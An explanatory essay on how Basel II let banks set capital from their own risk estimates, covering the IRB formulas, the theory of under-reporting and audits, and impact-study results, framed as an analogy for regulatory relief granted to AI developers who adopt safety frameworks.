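# Capital relief and banks' own risk ratings under Basel II: what it suggests about regulatory relief for AI developers

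## How Basel II let banks' own estimates set their capital

Basel II is an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold. Capital is funding, mainly shareholders' equity, that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors and other creditors lose money. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors from thirteen countries, published the agreement in June 2004. Under earlier rules, regulators alone decided how much capital each type of loan needed. Basel II let a bank, with its supervisor's permission, calculate much of the requirement from its own estimates of how risky its loans were.

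Using their own estimates promised many large banks a lower capital requirement, and the question ever since has been whether this led them to lower their estimates. Some AI laws and bills now offer developers a comparable bargain, in which a company gets a legal benefit, such as limited liability, for adopting a safety framework. The framework is a document that describes which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In both cases, the company that gains from a low estimate of risk helps produce the estimate.

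### Why regulators require capital

A bank's owners usually want less capital than its regulators do, because borrowing raises the return on the owners' own money. *The Basel Accords* (Eubanks 2006), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the example of a $1,000 project that pays back either $1,200 or $1,500 with equal odds. A bank that funds it entirely with its own money earns 20% or 50%. If the bank puts in $200 and borrows $800 at 10% interest, it owes $880 and keeps $320 or $620, a return of 60% or 210%. But if the project paid back only $800, the owners would lose their $200 and the lenders would be $80 short. Had the owners put in $400, the lenders would have got all their money back.

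Ordinary lenders would see this danger and charge more to a borrower with little capital. Depositors mostly do not, because government deposit insurance gives them little reason to watch the bank. Its owners can therefore take greater risks without fear that depositors will withdraw their money. The public insurer bears part of the loss if the bank fails, which is why regulators set a minimum level of capital.

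The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) separates the average loss a bank can expect on its loans each year from the higher losses of bad years. A bank can forecast the average loss and cover it through the interest it charges and the provisions it sets aside. Capital covers losses well above that average. Holding enough capital to survive the default of every borrower at once would be wasteful, so supervisors have to choose how rare a loss the minimum requirement should cover.

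### Basel I and its flat weight for company loans

The Basel Committee's first agreement, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (July 1988), is now known as Basel I. It aimed to make the international banking system sounder and to reduce the competitive advantage that some banks drew from looser national rules. Under the agreement, a bank multiplies each of its assets by a percentage, called the risk weight, and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. Its capital must be at least 8% of that total.

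The Committee deliberately kept the weights simple, with only five: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. *The New Basel Capital Accord* (Eubanks, 2004), an earlier briefing for Congress, lists the capital that different assets required. National government debt had a weight of zero and needed no capital, a claim on another bank needed 1.6% of its value, and a first mortgage on a home needed 4%. An ordinary loan to a company had a weight of 100%, so a bank had to hold $8 of capital for every $100 it lent, whether the borrower was a blue-chip manufacturer or a firm close to bankruptcy.

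Banks and regulators disliked this for different reasons. Banks thought $8 was too much capital for a loan to a very safe company, because the loan pays a low interest rate but has to earn a return on as much capital as a risky loan. Large banks had also built models that measured credit risk much more finely than five weights could. Regulators worried about how banks responded. A bank could sell its safest company loans to investors, which removed them from its balance sheet and freed the $8, and keep the riskier, higher-yielding ones. This is called regulatory arbitrage.

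Under Basel I, a bank's measured risk could differ widely from its actual risk. A hypothetical bank has $100 million of safe company loans, which lose $50,000 in an average year, and $100 million of risky ones, which lose $1.8 million. Basel I requires it to hold $16 million of capital. If it sells the safe loans, its measured risk halves and its capital requirement falls to $8 million, but its average yearly loss falls by less than 3%.

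Eubanks listed two further faults in Basel I. A bank's capital requirement could rise when it bought an asset to offset the risk of another, even though the bank had become safer. Basel I also had no explicit charge for operational risk, the risk of loss from fraud, failed systems and poor controls.

Eubanks thought adding more risk weights would help only up to a point, and that accurate requirements needed a judgement on each loan. The bank was the obvious party to make that judgement, since it had the borrower's accounts and payment history and had already built the models. Regulators had already let banks with large trading businesses use their own models to set capital against market losses since 1996, according to *Basel II and the Potential Effect on Insured Institutions*, an article from the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits.

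### Three ways to calculate the requirement

Basel II kept the 8% rule but changed how banks determine risk weights. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004) calls the greater use of banks' internal risk assessments "a significant innovation". For loans to companies, a bank could use one of three approaches.

Under the standardised approach, the regulator sets the weight using outside credit ratings. The Basel Committee's *The First Pillar*, the part of the agreement on minimum capital, sets the weight at 20% for a company rated AAA to AA-, 50% for A+ to A-, 100% for BBB+ to BB-, and 150% for anything lower. An unrated company gets 100%, as under Basel I. Many companies have no rating, so a bank that lends mainly to unrated companies would see little change in its weights.

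The other two approaches are versions of the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, in which the bank's estimates go into a formula that the Committee wrote. The estimates concern three quantities:

- Probability of default (PD) is the chance that the borrower defaults within a year. The bank sorts its borrowers into grades and estimates a PD for each grade.
- Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan that the bank expects to lose if the borrower defaults, after it has sold any collateral.
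- Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower would owe at that point, including any credit line it is likely to draw on before it fails.

The formula also uses the loan's maturity, the time left until repayment. In foundation IRB the bank estimates only the PD, while in advanced IRB it also estimates the LGD and EAD.

| For company loans | PD | LGD | EAD | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
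| Standardised | Not used; the weight depends on an outside rating | Not used | Regulator's rules | Not used |
| Foundation IRB | Bank | Regulator: 45% for an ordinary unsecured loan, 75% for one that ranks behind other debts | Regulator's rules | Usually 2.5 years |
| Advanced IRB | Bank | Bank | Bank | Bank's calculation |

For loans to households there was no foundation version, and a bank on the IRB approach had to estimate all three quantities itself.

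A bank needed its supervisor's explicit approval to use its own estimates, and had to show that its rating system could rank borrowers by risk and estimate that risk reasonably accurately. It also had to use the estimates in running its own business. This was a partial check, because a bank that understated its PDs to the regulator would, in principle, also be pricing its loans on them. The Committee wanted at least five years of data behind each PD and three years' experience with the rating system. National supervisors could relax both conditions in the first years, and at the start two years of data were enough.

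The Basel Committee clearly foresaw that banks might choose whichever approach required the least capital. A bank that adopted IRB for some of its loans had to extend it across the group under a plan agreed with its supervisor, and could return to a simpler approach only in extraordinary circumstances. The plan was supposed to be based on what was practical, not on a desire to minimize capital. It is less clear how a supervisor was supposed to tell whether a bank wanted better risk management or a lower capital requirement, since the plan would have looked much the same in either case.

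### The formula for a company loan

The IRB formula estimates how much a loan would cost the bank in a very bad year, and subtracts the average cost, which the bank should already have covered. In symbols, with K as the capital requirement per unit of money lent:

K = LGD × (S − PD) × A

S is the probability of default in the very bad year and A is an adjustment for maturity. The formula for S is

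S = N[ (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ]

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a point on the bell curve into a probability, and G is its inverse. The Committee took the following reasoning from work by the economists Robert Merton and Oldrich Vasicek.

1. A company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. If changes in asset value follow a bell curve, a PD of 1% places the point of default 2.33 standard deviations below the average. G does this conversion.
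2. Part of the change in a company's assets comes from the state of the economy, which affects all borrowers together, and the rest is peculiar to the company. R, the asset correlation, measures how much comes from the economy.
3. The formula sets the economy to its worst state in a thousand years, which is the 0.999, and shifts the point of default accordingly. N converts the shifted point back into a probability.

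The bank does not choose R. It follows from the PD:

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

R is therefore close to 24% for the safest borrowers and falls towards 12% for the riskiest, because the Committee found that weaker companies tend to fail for reasons of their own. Smaller companies get a somewhat lower R. The maturity adjustment also depends on the PD:

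A = (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

M is the maturity in years. Long loans need more capital than short ones, and the difference is greatest for safe borrowers, who have more room to deteriorate. Risk-weighted assets are 12.5 × K × EAD. Because 12.5 is one divided by 8%, the 8% rule gives a capital requirement of exactly K × EAD.

The Committee picked the one-in-a-thousand level partly to allow for mistakes in banks' own estimates. That margin helps with honest errors, which make some estimates too high and others too low. It protects less well against estimates that are consistently too low, and a bank still needs less capital if its estimates are lower.

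The capital required for a loan also depends only on that loan, not on what else the bank holds. The Committee wanted this because a calculation over the whole portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. As a side effect, a bank can calculate exactly how much capital a lower estimate on any one loan would save.

### Halving the probability of default

Under Basel I, an unsecured loan of €1 million to a large company needed €80,000 of capital. The table shows the IRB calculation for the same loan at PDs of 1% and 0.5%, with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years.

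| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Asset correlation, R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Probability of default in the very bad year, S | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| S minus PD | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Multiplied by the LGD of 45% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Maturity adjustment, A | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital requirement, K | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |
| Capital for the €1 million loan | €73,900 | €55,700 |

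The risk weights match the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights*, an annex to the agreement that lists 92.32% and 69.61% for these two cases. Halving the PD cuts the required capital by about €18,200, or a quarter. The reduction is less than half because a severe recession multiplies a small PD by a larger factor than a large one, and because the correlation and the maturity adjustment both rise as the PD falls.

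In the same annex, the IRB weight reaches 100% at a PD of a little under 1.3%. A loan to an unrated company requires less capital under IRB than under the standardised approach if the company's PD is below that level, and more if it is above. A bank with mostly sound borrowers would therefore save capital even if all its estimates were accurate. In a trial calculation by 26 US institutions, reported by the FDIC, minimum required capital fell by 15.5% on average, before the transitional limits that regulators planned.

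### What a lower estimate is worth

LGD stands outside the brackets in the formula, so capital is proportional to it. If an advanced IRB bank lowers its LGD from 45% to 34%, it saves as much capital on the loan above as it would by halving the PD, and the percentage saved is the same for safe and risky borrowers. EAD works in the same way. Eubanks reproduced FDIC figures in which the requirement for a $100 loan to a company rated B ranges from $3.97, with an LGD of 10% and one year to maturity, to $41.65, with an LGD of 90% and five years. Basel I required $8 in both cases.

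Capital rises with PD, but more slowly as PD increases. Cutting the PD by half a percentage point lowers the risk weight by 33 points if the bank starts from 0.75%, by 23 points from 1%, by 13 from 1.5% and by only 6 from 3%. On a €1 million loan, that reduces required capital by about €26,600 from a starting PD of 0.75% and €5,000 from 3%. If banks instead understate PDs proportionally, say by halving every one, the saving in euros is similar across the middle of the range and larger for very risky borrowers. Safe loans stand out because a smaller error, in percentage points, produces the same saving.

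Small errors are also the hardest to catch. A bank with 400 company borrowers, each owing €1 million and each with a true PD of 0.5%, should expect four defaults over two years, the shortest data history the Committee would accept at the start. Even if defaults were independent, the bank would have about a one in four chance of seeing two or fewer, and two is the average number that a PD of 0.25% would produce. A bank that reported 0.25% based on that record would save about €6.4 million in capital, and its supervisor would have no evidence that the estimate was wrong. More years of data help less than one might hope, because defaults cluster in recessions and a run of good years can make any portfolio look safer than it is.

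A bank can lower its capital requirement without lying, because an estimate of the probability of default (PD) rests on many defensible choices, such as which years to include, how to sort borrowers into grades, and how much caution to add where defaults are few. Each choice moves the requirement, and the bank usually knows in which direction. Since a higher estimate means holding more capital, the bank has an incentive to make the choices that lower it.

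## What theory says about rewarding low risk estimates

A bank that lowers its estimates takes a risk, because its supervisor may notice and punish it. Economists therefore treat under-reporting as a kind of bet: the bank collects a saving every year and now and then pays a penalty. On average it gains when

yearly saving on capital > chance of detection in a year × penalty

A bank with €100 billion of loans like the one in the worked example, all with a true PD of 1%, needs €7.39 billion of capital at a risk weight of 92.3%. If it reports a PD of 0.5%, the weight falls to 69.6% and the requirement to €5.57 billion, which frees €1.82 billion. The yearly saving depends on how much more the bank pays for shareholders' money than for borrowed money. If shareholders expect 12% a year and depositors accept 2%, the difference is 10 percentage points and the bank saves about €182 million a year.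 Some economists put the difference lower, because a bank with more capital is a safer investment and its shareholders should accept a smaller return. At 5 points, the saving is €91 million.

If supervisors have a one in ten chance of catching the bank in any year, only a penalty above €1.82 billion, about a third of the capital it holds, will deter it. Ordering the bank to correct its estimates and raise the missing capital would fall far short, because it would then hold only what an honest bank had held all along, and it would keep the money it had saved in the meantime.

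In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) pointed out that banks had discretion in using their models and faced no specified penalty when a model performed badly. They recommended drawing on the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's 1994 result that laws relying on people to report their own conduct work only if the expected punishment exceeds the cost of reporting. For the bank above, an honest report costs €182 million a year. Kaplow and Shavell's condition is the same inequality seen from the regulator's side, and the regulator can meet it by raising the expected punishment or making honest reporting cheaper.

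The inequality is very sensitive to quantities that outsiders cannot measure. With a penalty of €2 billion and a one in ten chance of detection, the expected punishment is €200 million and the bank reports honestly. If the chance is one in twelve, the expected punishment falls to €167 million and the bank under-reports. A model like this can show that under-reporting is possible and which conditions favour it, but not how many banks do it or how far they go. The same is true of the more elaborate models below.

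### Auditing the banks that look safest

The chance of detection depends partly on which banks supervisors audit. Prescott (2004), in *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation*, added audits to a model of capital regulation and found that supervisors should audit the safest banks most, because those hold the least capital. This is counterintuitive, since the danger seems greatest at risky banks.

A bank gains only by claiming to be safer than it is, so lower risk estimates need more frequent audits. Suppose the highest true PD in the example is 1%, an audit always uncovers the truth, and the penalty is €2 billion. A bank that reports 1% cannot be understating its risk, so the supervisor doesn't need to audit it. A bank with a true PD of 1% saves €182 million a year by reporting 0.5%, so the supervisor has to audit at least 9% of such reports to make lying unprofitable. Reporting 0.25% gives a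 risk weight of 49.5% and saves €343 million, so the supervisor has to audit 17% of those reports.

Prescott used this result to argue for supervisory review, the part of Basel II in which supervisors check the accuracy of banks' reports. The calculation assumes that an audit always detects a false report. If an audit exposes only half of all false reports, the supervisor needs twice as many audits. The small, safe-looking errors that Prescott's result singles out also take the longest to show up in default records.

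### Penalties a bank can pay

A penalty deters only a bank that can pay it. The bank that reports falsely in the example has €5.57 billion of capital. If a bad year costs it €5 billion, a fine can take at most €0.57 billion, however large the official penalty. Its shareholders know this in advance, because limited liability caps their losses at what they put in.

Blum (2008), in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, considered supervisors with limited ability to identify or punish dishonest banks. He found that capital requirements based on reported risk may then not be enough to get truthful reports, and that regulators may also need a leverage ratio, which is a minimum level of capital set as a share of total assets, whatever their risk. With a leverage ratio, the owners have more to lose if the bank fails, which makes risk-taking less attractive, and the supervisor can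 take more money from the bank if it catches a false report.

The level of the minimum determines which banks it constrains. Basel III, the later revision of the agreement, set it at 3%, which only constrains a bank whose average risk weight is below 37.5%. A bank with only the company loans in the example would have to report a PD below about 0.15% to fall below that threshold. A bank with many mortgages and government bonds can fall below it much more easily.

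### Choosing among risk models

In practice a bank submits a whole model of its losses, and the PD is only one of that model's outputs. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) uses a theoretical model to study how banks choose which risk model to submit.

1. The regulator announces how much capital each possible risk model will require, and what penalty the bank will owe for each level of defaults that may follow.
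2. The bank, which knows the correct model, reports that one or a more optimistic one. A false report costs it something, because it has to spend time persuading the supervisor and may mislead its own staff. The cost grows with the distance from the truth. The bank can also decline and use the standardised approach.
3. The bank has a fixed amount of capital and lends as much as the requirement for its reported model allows.
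4. Some borrowers default, and the bank pays any penalty.

The regulator can get honest reports without any audit if the models' predictions for ordinary years differ enough for one year's losses to distinguish them. Suppose a safe bank would earn €100 million under the standardised approach and a risky bank €90 million. The safe bank has a 90% chance of low losses and the risky one 60%. The regulator sets the penalties so that a bank reporting the optimistic model keeps €111 million if losses are low and nothing if they are high, while a bank reporting the cautious model keeps €90 million either way. The safe bank then earns €100 million on average. A risky bank that pretends to be safe earns €67 million on average, so it does better to tell the truth. But if the risky bank had an 88% chance of low losses, pretending would earn it about €98 million on average, and it would lie.

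Regulators already use a version of this for market risk, where a bank must hold more capital if its trading losses exceed its own forecast too often. A bank makes about 250 of these forecasts a year. Credit models usually forecast a year ahead, so the supervisor gets only one result a year for each grade of borrower. Colliard considers these models extremely difficult to check against outcomes.

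He also identified a limit that more data would not remove. Risk models often agree about ordinary years, for which there are plenty of records, and differ about rare disasters. A bank that reports the optimistic model is allowed to run with little capital, so the disaster that would expose the report bankrupts the bank first. Nothing is left to fine. Colliard found three ways out, all of them expensive:

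- The regulator can promise to rescue failing banks that had reported high risk, and only those.
- It can require so much capital that every bank survives long enough to be fined, which makes the safe banks hold more than they need.
- It can let banks that report high risk keep some extra profit.

Where regulators use no penalties, Colliard proposes making capital requirements respond less to reported risk than the real differences in risk would justify. In the €100 billion example, narrowing the gap between the two risk weights from 22.7 points to 10 would cut the yearly gain from a false report from €182 million to €80 million. A bank whose loans really had a PD of 0.5% would then hold more capital than its risk warranted. Narrowing the gap addresses the other half of the Kaplow and Shavell condition, since it makes an honest report of high risk cheaper relative to a false one.

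Colliard and Blum disagree about the leverage ratio. Colliard argued that it can lead more banks to choose optimistic models. The ratio binds on the safest banks, because their risk-based requirement is the lowest, so they lend less and interest rates rise. Riskier banks, which the ratio does not constrain, then earn more on each extra loan and have a stronger reason to report low risk so that they can lend more. Colliard noted that Blum's model has only two kinds of bank and two levels of loss, and that with two kinds of bank a leverage ratio is equivalent to a flatter schedule of capital requirements.

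Colliard's objection holds only if the minimum binds on enough lending to move interest rates and banks cannot raise new capital cheaply. The second condition probably holds here, because a bank that could raise capital cheaply would gain little by under-reporting risk. Whether the first holds will vary from one loan market to another. Blum's two effects would still operate under Colliard's assumptions, so evidence is needed to determine the net result.

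The journal version of Colliard's *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* considers audits instead of penalties. The supervisor can discourage optimistic models by auditing them, and again makes capital less sensitive to risk, this time to save on audit costs. In the model, if a national supervisor prefers different capital ratios from those in an international agreement, its best policy is to tolerate biased models, so a low chance of detection can be the supervisor's choice.

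### The case for paying banks to measure risk

All the models so far treat relief as a temptation that regulators have to contain, but relief may also help pay for better rating systems. A good system needs years of data, specialist staff and constant checking, and the bank bears the whole cost while depositors, the public insurer and borrowers share the benefit. Feess and Hege, whose model comes next, cite a 2001 paper by Gersbach and Wehrspohn, which argued that banks will invest too little in rating systems because a better system finds more bad loans and so raises the capital requirement. Without some relief, then, it may be cheaper for a bank not to measure its risks well.

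*The Basel II Accord* (Feess and Hege, 2004) models an economy with two banks. Half of all projects are safe and half are risky. The safe ones have a steady success rate. The outcomes of the risky ones are correlated, so the share that succeeds can be anything from zero to 100%, with an average of 50%. At first nobody can tell the two kinds apart, and only one bank can buy a rating system that distinguishes them perfectly.

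Suppose that 70% of safe projects succeed and that each bank's own capital equals 5% of all lending in the economy. If neither bank has a rating system, the regulator requires both to hold 10% capital, and each makes half the loans and fails with a probability of 38%. If one bank buys a rating system and uses it to pick the safe projects, the best policy is to lower its requirement to 6.7%. That bank then makes three quarters of all loans and never fails. The other bank must hold 20% and still fails 40% of the time, but it makes only a quarter of the loans. The average share of lending held by a failing bank therefore drops from 38% to 10%. These probabilities are far too high for real banks because the model treats the whole economy as a single period, but the direction of the change does not depend on that.

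The result holds even though Feess and Hege assumed that the bank can misreport its loans freely. The bank therefore puts every loan in the category that needs the least capital, and the regulator learns nothing from the reports. Relief is still worth granting because the bank uses its private knowledge to choose better loans. If this is right, evidence that banks' estimates are too low would not by itself show that the relief was a mistake.

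The conditions are demanding, however. The bank must find safe lending more profitable than a gamble with depositors' money, which requires a clear difference in average returns and enough capital at stake. With the same 5% of capital, the full relief is the best policy if at least 63% of safe projects succeed. If fewer than about 60% succeed, a bank allowed to make half the loans would choose the risky projects. The regulator then has to set a higher capital requirement for it than for the bank without a rating system, which limits it to a smaller share of lending.

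Feess and Hege raised two further difficulties with their own case for relief:

- A capital discount is a poor way to pay for a rating system. The regulator wants to encourage the investment and also to decide how much risk each bank carries, and a single number cannot do both jobs well. A lump sum does better. Relief also grows with the size of the loan book and continues every year, whatever the system cost to build.
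- Banks may adopt too eagerly. Owners count their own gains and ignore the worse borrowers left to other banks. A bank could even build the system, keep it from the regulator and use it to pick the riskiest loans. The regulator might then have to pay the bank just to bring it under supervision, so rapid and widespread adoption would be no proof that the policy was working.

### Three things that "pull" can mean

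Relief can pull banks towards three different kinds of behaviour, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

A bank may adopt the IRB approach simply because it requires less capital. Suppose all the companies in the €100 billion portfolio are unrated, so that the standardised approach gives them a weight of 100%. If their true PD is 0.5%, the bank saves about €243 million a year by adopting IRB and reporting honestly. If their true PD is 1%, honest adoption saves only €61 million, and reporting 0.5% adds the €182 million. The total saving would look the same in both cases. Since a rating system is not much cheaper for a small bank, this incentive should mainly affect large banks, and *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) reports that only the largest banks in Germany adopted IRB.

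Capital relief may also bias the many defensible choices of method behind a risk estimate, because people inside the bank are more receptive to options that lower the requirement. Estimates should then fall short of later defaults, especially where the saving matters most to the bank and where outsiders know least about the borrower. Plosser and Santos expected to see this at banks with little capital to spare and on loans to private companies. They also considered a rival explanation, that some banks are less cautious than others. That difference should persist whatever a bank's capital position, while a response to incentives should vary with it.

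A bank that deliberately misreports believes one number and gives the supervisor another. What it believes should show up elsewhere, most obviously in the interest rates it charges. If a bank reports two loans as equally safe but charges much more for one of them, it probably knows something it has not reported. Behn and colleagues proposed another check, which is to follow existing loans as they move from the standardised approach to IRB. A bank that was deliberately understating risk would have reason to cut the PD at that moment, even though nothing about the borrower had changed. A bank whose bias came from the way it built its models might show no such drop.

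The models differ in what they lead one to expect:

| Model | What one should observe |
|---|---|
| Basic inequality | More under-reporting where capital is expensive for the bank, detection unlikely and penalties small |
| Prescott | More under-reporting among banks that report low risk, unless supervisors audit those banks most |
| Blum | More under-reporting where supervisors are weak and banks have little capital, and less after a leverage ratio starts to bind |
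| Colliard | More under-reporting when demand for loans rises or requirements tighten, including through a leverage ratio |
| Feess and Hege | Banks with rating systems grow and choose safer loans if safe lending pays well enough, and otherwise choose riskier ones |
| Honest error | Estimates that miss, but by an amount unrelated to a bank's capital, the demand for loans or the rules |

The last row matters because estimates that turn out too low are, on their own, weak evidence that banks understated risk on purpose. Honest banks would also be too optimistic after a run of good years. Colliard's test is whether the choice of model depends on factors that should not matter to an analyst who only wants an accurate forecast.

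Researchers have drawn opposite predictions from the shape of the IRB curve. Behn and colleagues expected the most under-reporting on safe loans, where a small cut in the PD saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos expected the largest cuts on risky loans, because a bank has to cut the PD further there to get the same saving. For example, cutting the PD from 0.75% to 0.25% lowers the risk weight by 33 points, but the same reduction on a loan at 3% requires a cut to about 1.1%. Both arguments are sound, and which of them applies depends on whether a bank worries more about the size of each misstatement or aims for a target level of capital. Finding more bias at one end of the scale is therefore not, on its own, evidence of motive.

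## What the impact studies projected

How much a bank gains from the IRB approach depends on the loans it holds. Before Basel II took effect, regulators asked banks to work out the gain in quantitative impact studies (QIS), in which each bank calculates what a proposed rule would require of it. The Basel Committee began QIS 3 in October 2002, when the agreement was still a draft. US regulators ran a separate study, QIS-4, in the winter of 2004–05, and the Committee ran QIS 5 on the agreed text in late 2005.

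Banks spent most of their effort filling in spreadsheets. Under the *QIS-4 Instructions* (2004), a bank sorted its loans into at most 20 levels of PD and 15 of LGD, and the spreadsheet applied the IRB formulas. Another sheet calculated the Basel I requirement for the same loans. If a bank's systems could not yet produce an estimate, regulators asked for an informed assessment on a "best-efforts" basis. Banks also described their methods in a questionnaire and later discussed them with supervisors. The spreadsheets flagged totals that did not match, but no supervisor validated the PDs and LGDs.

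| | QIS 3 | QIS-4 | QIS 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When banks did the work | From October 2002 | October 2004 to January 2005 | October to December 2005 |
| Participants | More than 350 banks in 43 countries | 26 US institutions | 356 banks in 31 countries; the Committee added the QIS-4 data where it could |
| Approaches calculated | All three, though most banks did only the standardised one | Advanced IRB only | Usually the one the bank planned to use, often with the next simpler one |
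| Economy | Weak in some countries | Good | Good in most countries |
| Supervisors' check on the estimates | None | None before submission | A questionnaire on data quality; many models still awaited approval |

### QIS 3 and the advantage for smaller banks

The Basel Committee's *Supplementary Information on QIS3* (2003) gives projections for banks in the G10, the Committee's name for its thirteen member countries. It separates large banks, meaning diversified, internationally active banks with more than €3 billion of Tier 1 capital, from all others. Tier 1 is the strongest kind of capital, mostly shareholders' equity. Large banks would need 11% more capital than under Basel I if they used the standardised approach, 3% more under foundation IRB and 2% less under advanced IRB. The other banks would need 3% more under the standardised approach and 19% less under foundation IRB.

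These averages come from different sets of banks, since 185 G10 banks completed the standardised calculation, 109 the foundation IRB one and 57 the advanced one. The Basel Committee therefore recalculated the standardised figures for only the banks that had also completed the foundation IRB calculation. Large banks' capital requirement would rise by 10% under the standardised approach and 3% under foundation IRB, so foundation IRB would save them about 6%. Smaller banks' requirement would rise by 1% under the standardised approach and fall by 19% under foundation IRB, a saving of about 20%. A little over half of the smaller banks' saving would come from loans to households. The Committee described the incentive to move to foundation IRB as strong, especially for smaller banks.

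The new charge for operational risk offset part of the fall in requirements for credit risk. It added about 10% to large banks' requirements and does not depend on a bank's ratings of its borrowers. For credit risk alone, large banks' requirements fell by 7% under foundation IRB and 13% under advanced IRB. *Basel's Third Quantitative Impact Study* (2003), a slide presentation of the results, reported a 17% fall for credit risk and an 11% charge for operational risk at the 22 US bank holding companies that took part, a net reduction of 6%.

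The Committee thought QIS 3 overstated the eventual requirements, partly because banks had not identified all the credit lines they could cancel at any time, which need no capital. If the Committee was right, the relief would be larger than the study indicated. According to the slides, results for individual banks could have substantial margins of error.

### QIS-4 and the fall in US requirements

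The 26 institutions in QIS-4, fifteen of which had also taken part in QIS-3, calculated their capital requirements only under advanced IRB, the one approach that US regulators planned to adopt. *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006), which the Federal Reserve published jointly with the FDIC and two other regulators, reports that minimum required capital for the whole group would fall by 12.5%, or by 15.5% after counting reserves.

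| | Change in requirement, all institutions together | Change at the median institution | Share of the Basel I requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity lines (credit lines secured on a house) | −74.3% | −78.6% | 6.1% |
| Other home mortgages | −61.4% | −72.7% | 11.1% |
| Wholesale credit (companies, banks, governments, commercial property) | −24.6% | −24.5% | 44.3% |
| Credit cards and similar lending | +66.0% | +62.8% | 6.1% |
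| Total before counting reserves | −12.5% | −23.8% | 100% |
| Total after counting reserves | −15.5% | −26.3% | |

Home-equity lines and mortgages made up 17% of the old capital requirement but accounted for 11.4 percentage points of its fall, slightly more than wholesale credit did. Credit cards increased the requirement by 4 points and the operational risk charge by 9.2. Without the operational risk charge, the total requirement would have fallen by about 22%.

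The institutions' own estimates explain why the results for mortgages and cards differ so much. For mortgages, they estimated an average PD of 1.4% and an average LGD of 17.7%, which is low because a house usually covers most of the debt. The average risk weight was 21.6%, compared with 50% for a first mortgage under Basel I. For cards, they estimated an average PD of 4.5% and an average LGD of 91.7%, and the average risk weight was 126.8%. The formula therefore raised requirements sharply for some lending, even though the banks supplied the inputs.

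The home-equity figure deserves the most suspicion. In *Basel II*, his testimony to Congress as a director of the FDIC, Curry (2005) said that insured banks' holdings of these credit lines had tripled in five years. He thought that lenders' standards had loosened considerably meanwhile. Few of the loans were old enough to have gone bad, so recent losses were low, and he attributed the roughly 80% cut in capital to that record. A bank could honestly report its loss history for these loans and still be far too optimistic about future losses. US house prices began a long fall about two years after the date of the data.

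The median institution's capital requirement, after counting reserves, fell by 26%, compared with 15.5% for the group as a whole. The group figure weights each institution by its requirement, so a few large ones can dominate it. Large institutions do seem to have had somewhat smaller reductions, since the median reduction was only 21.7% when institutions were weighted by the size of their loans and other exposures. In the preliminary results that Curry described, several institutions reported cuts of 30 to 50%, while others reported increases of as much as 60%. An institution with a large card business could have good reason to avoid the new approach.

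### Why both 12.5% and 15.5% appear

Basel I let a bank count some of its loan-loss reserves towards its 8% capital requirement. The final IRB formula leaves out average losses, so a bank using it compares its reserves with those losses instead. The bank must deduct any shortfall from its capital and can add any surplus up to a limit. Because Basel II changed both the requirement and what counts towards it, comparing only risk-weighted assets, as earlier studies had done, would have been misleading.

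The US agencies used two measures instead. Minimum required capital is the total capital and reserves that a bank must have, including cover for average losses. This measure fell by 12.5%. Effective minimum required capital subtracts the reserves that count towards that total, leaving what the bank must find from other sources. It fell by 15.5%.

Suppose a bank needed $100 of capital and reserves under Basel I and needs $87.50 under Basel II, a fall of 12.5%. If $19.40 of reserves counts under both sets of rules, the other capital the bank needs falls from $80.60 to $68.10. The reduction is the same $12.50, but it is 15.5% of the smaller starting amount. The example uses $19.40 because that amount reproduces the two published figures, 12.5% and 15.5%. In practice, the amount of reserves that counted could differ between the two sets of rules.

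The 15.5% figure is closer to what a bank's owners would save. The agencies used the 12.5% measure for individual types of loan because they could not divide a bank's reserves among loan types. The FDIC's *QIS 4 Preliminary Change in Minimum Capital Requirements of 26 Participating Institutions* (2005) lists the two totals together, so it is easy to quote either without its definition. For Tier 1 capital alone, the projected fall was 22% for the group and 31% for the median bank.

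### The same loan at different banks

A bank's required capital might fall because its loans are safe. To find out how much of the variation between banks reflected real differences in risk, the agencies compared different banks' estimates for the same loans. Large US corporate loans are often syndicated, meaning that one bank arranges the loan and sells shares of it to others. These banks hold claims on the same borrower under the same contract, so their estimates of its PD should be close.

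The agencies collected risk estimates for a set of these loans from some of the institutions in QIS-4. The resulting capital requirements differed significantly, and certain institutions tended to have lower requirements than others across the loans. In *Development of the New Basel Capital Accords*, his Senate testimony as FDIC chairman, Powell (2005) took one institution as the benchmark and said that the others' requirements for identical loans ranged from 30% less to 190% more. If the benchmark bank needed $5 of capital, another bank needed as little as $3.50 or as much as $14.50 for the same risk.

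For mortgages, the agencies specified a type of loan and asked several institutions to estimate its risk. One example was a loan at least three years old, for 80% of the house's value, with an interest rate fixed for the first five years and a borrower with a credit score of 720. According to Powell, risk weights on identical mortgage products ranged from 5% to 80%. The capital required for a $200,000 mortgage would therefore range from $800 to $12,800. This comparison is looser than the one for syndicated loans because each bank drew on its own customers, who could differ in ways the description left out, such as where they lived.

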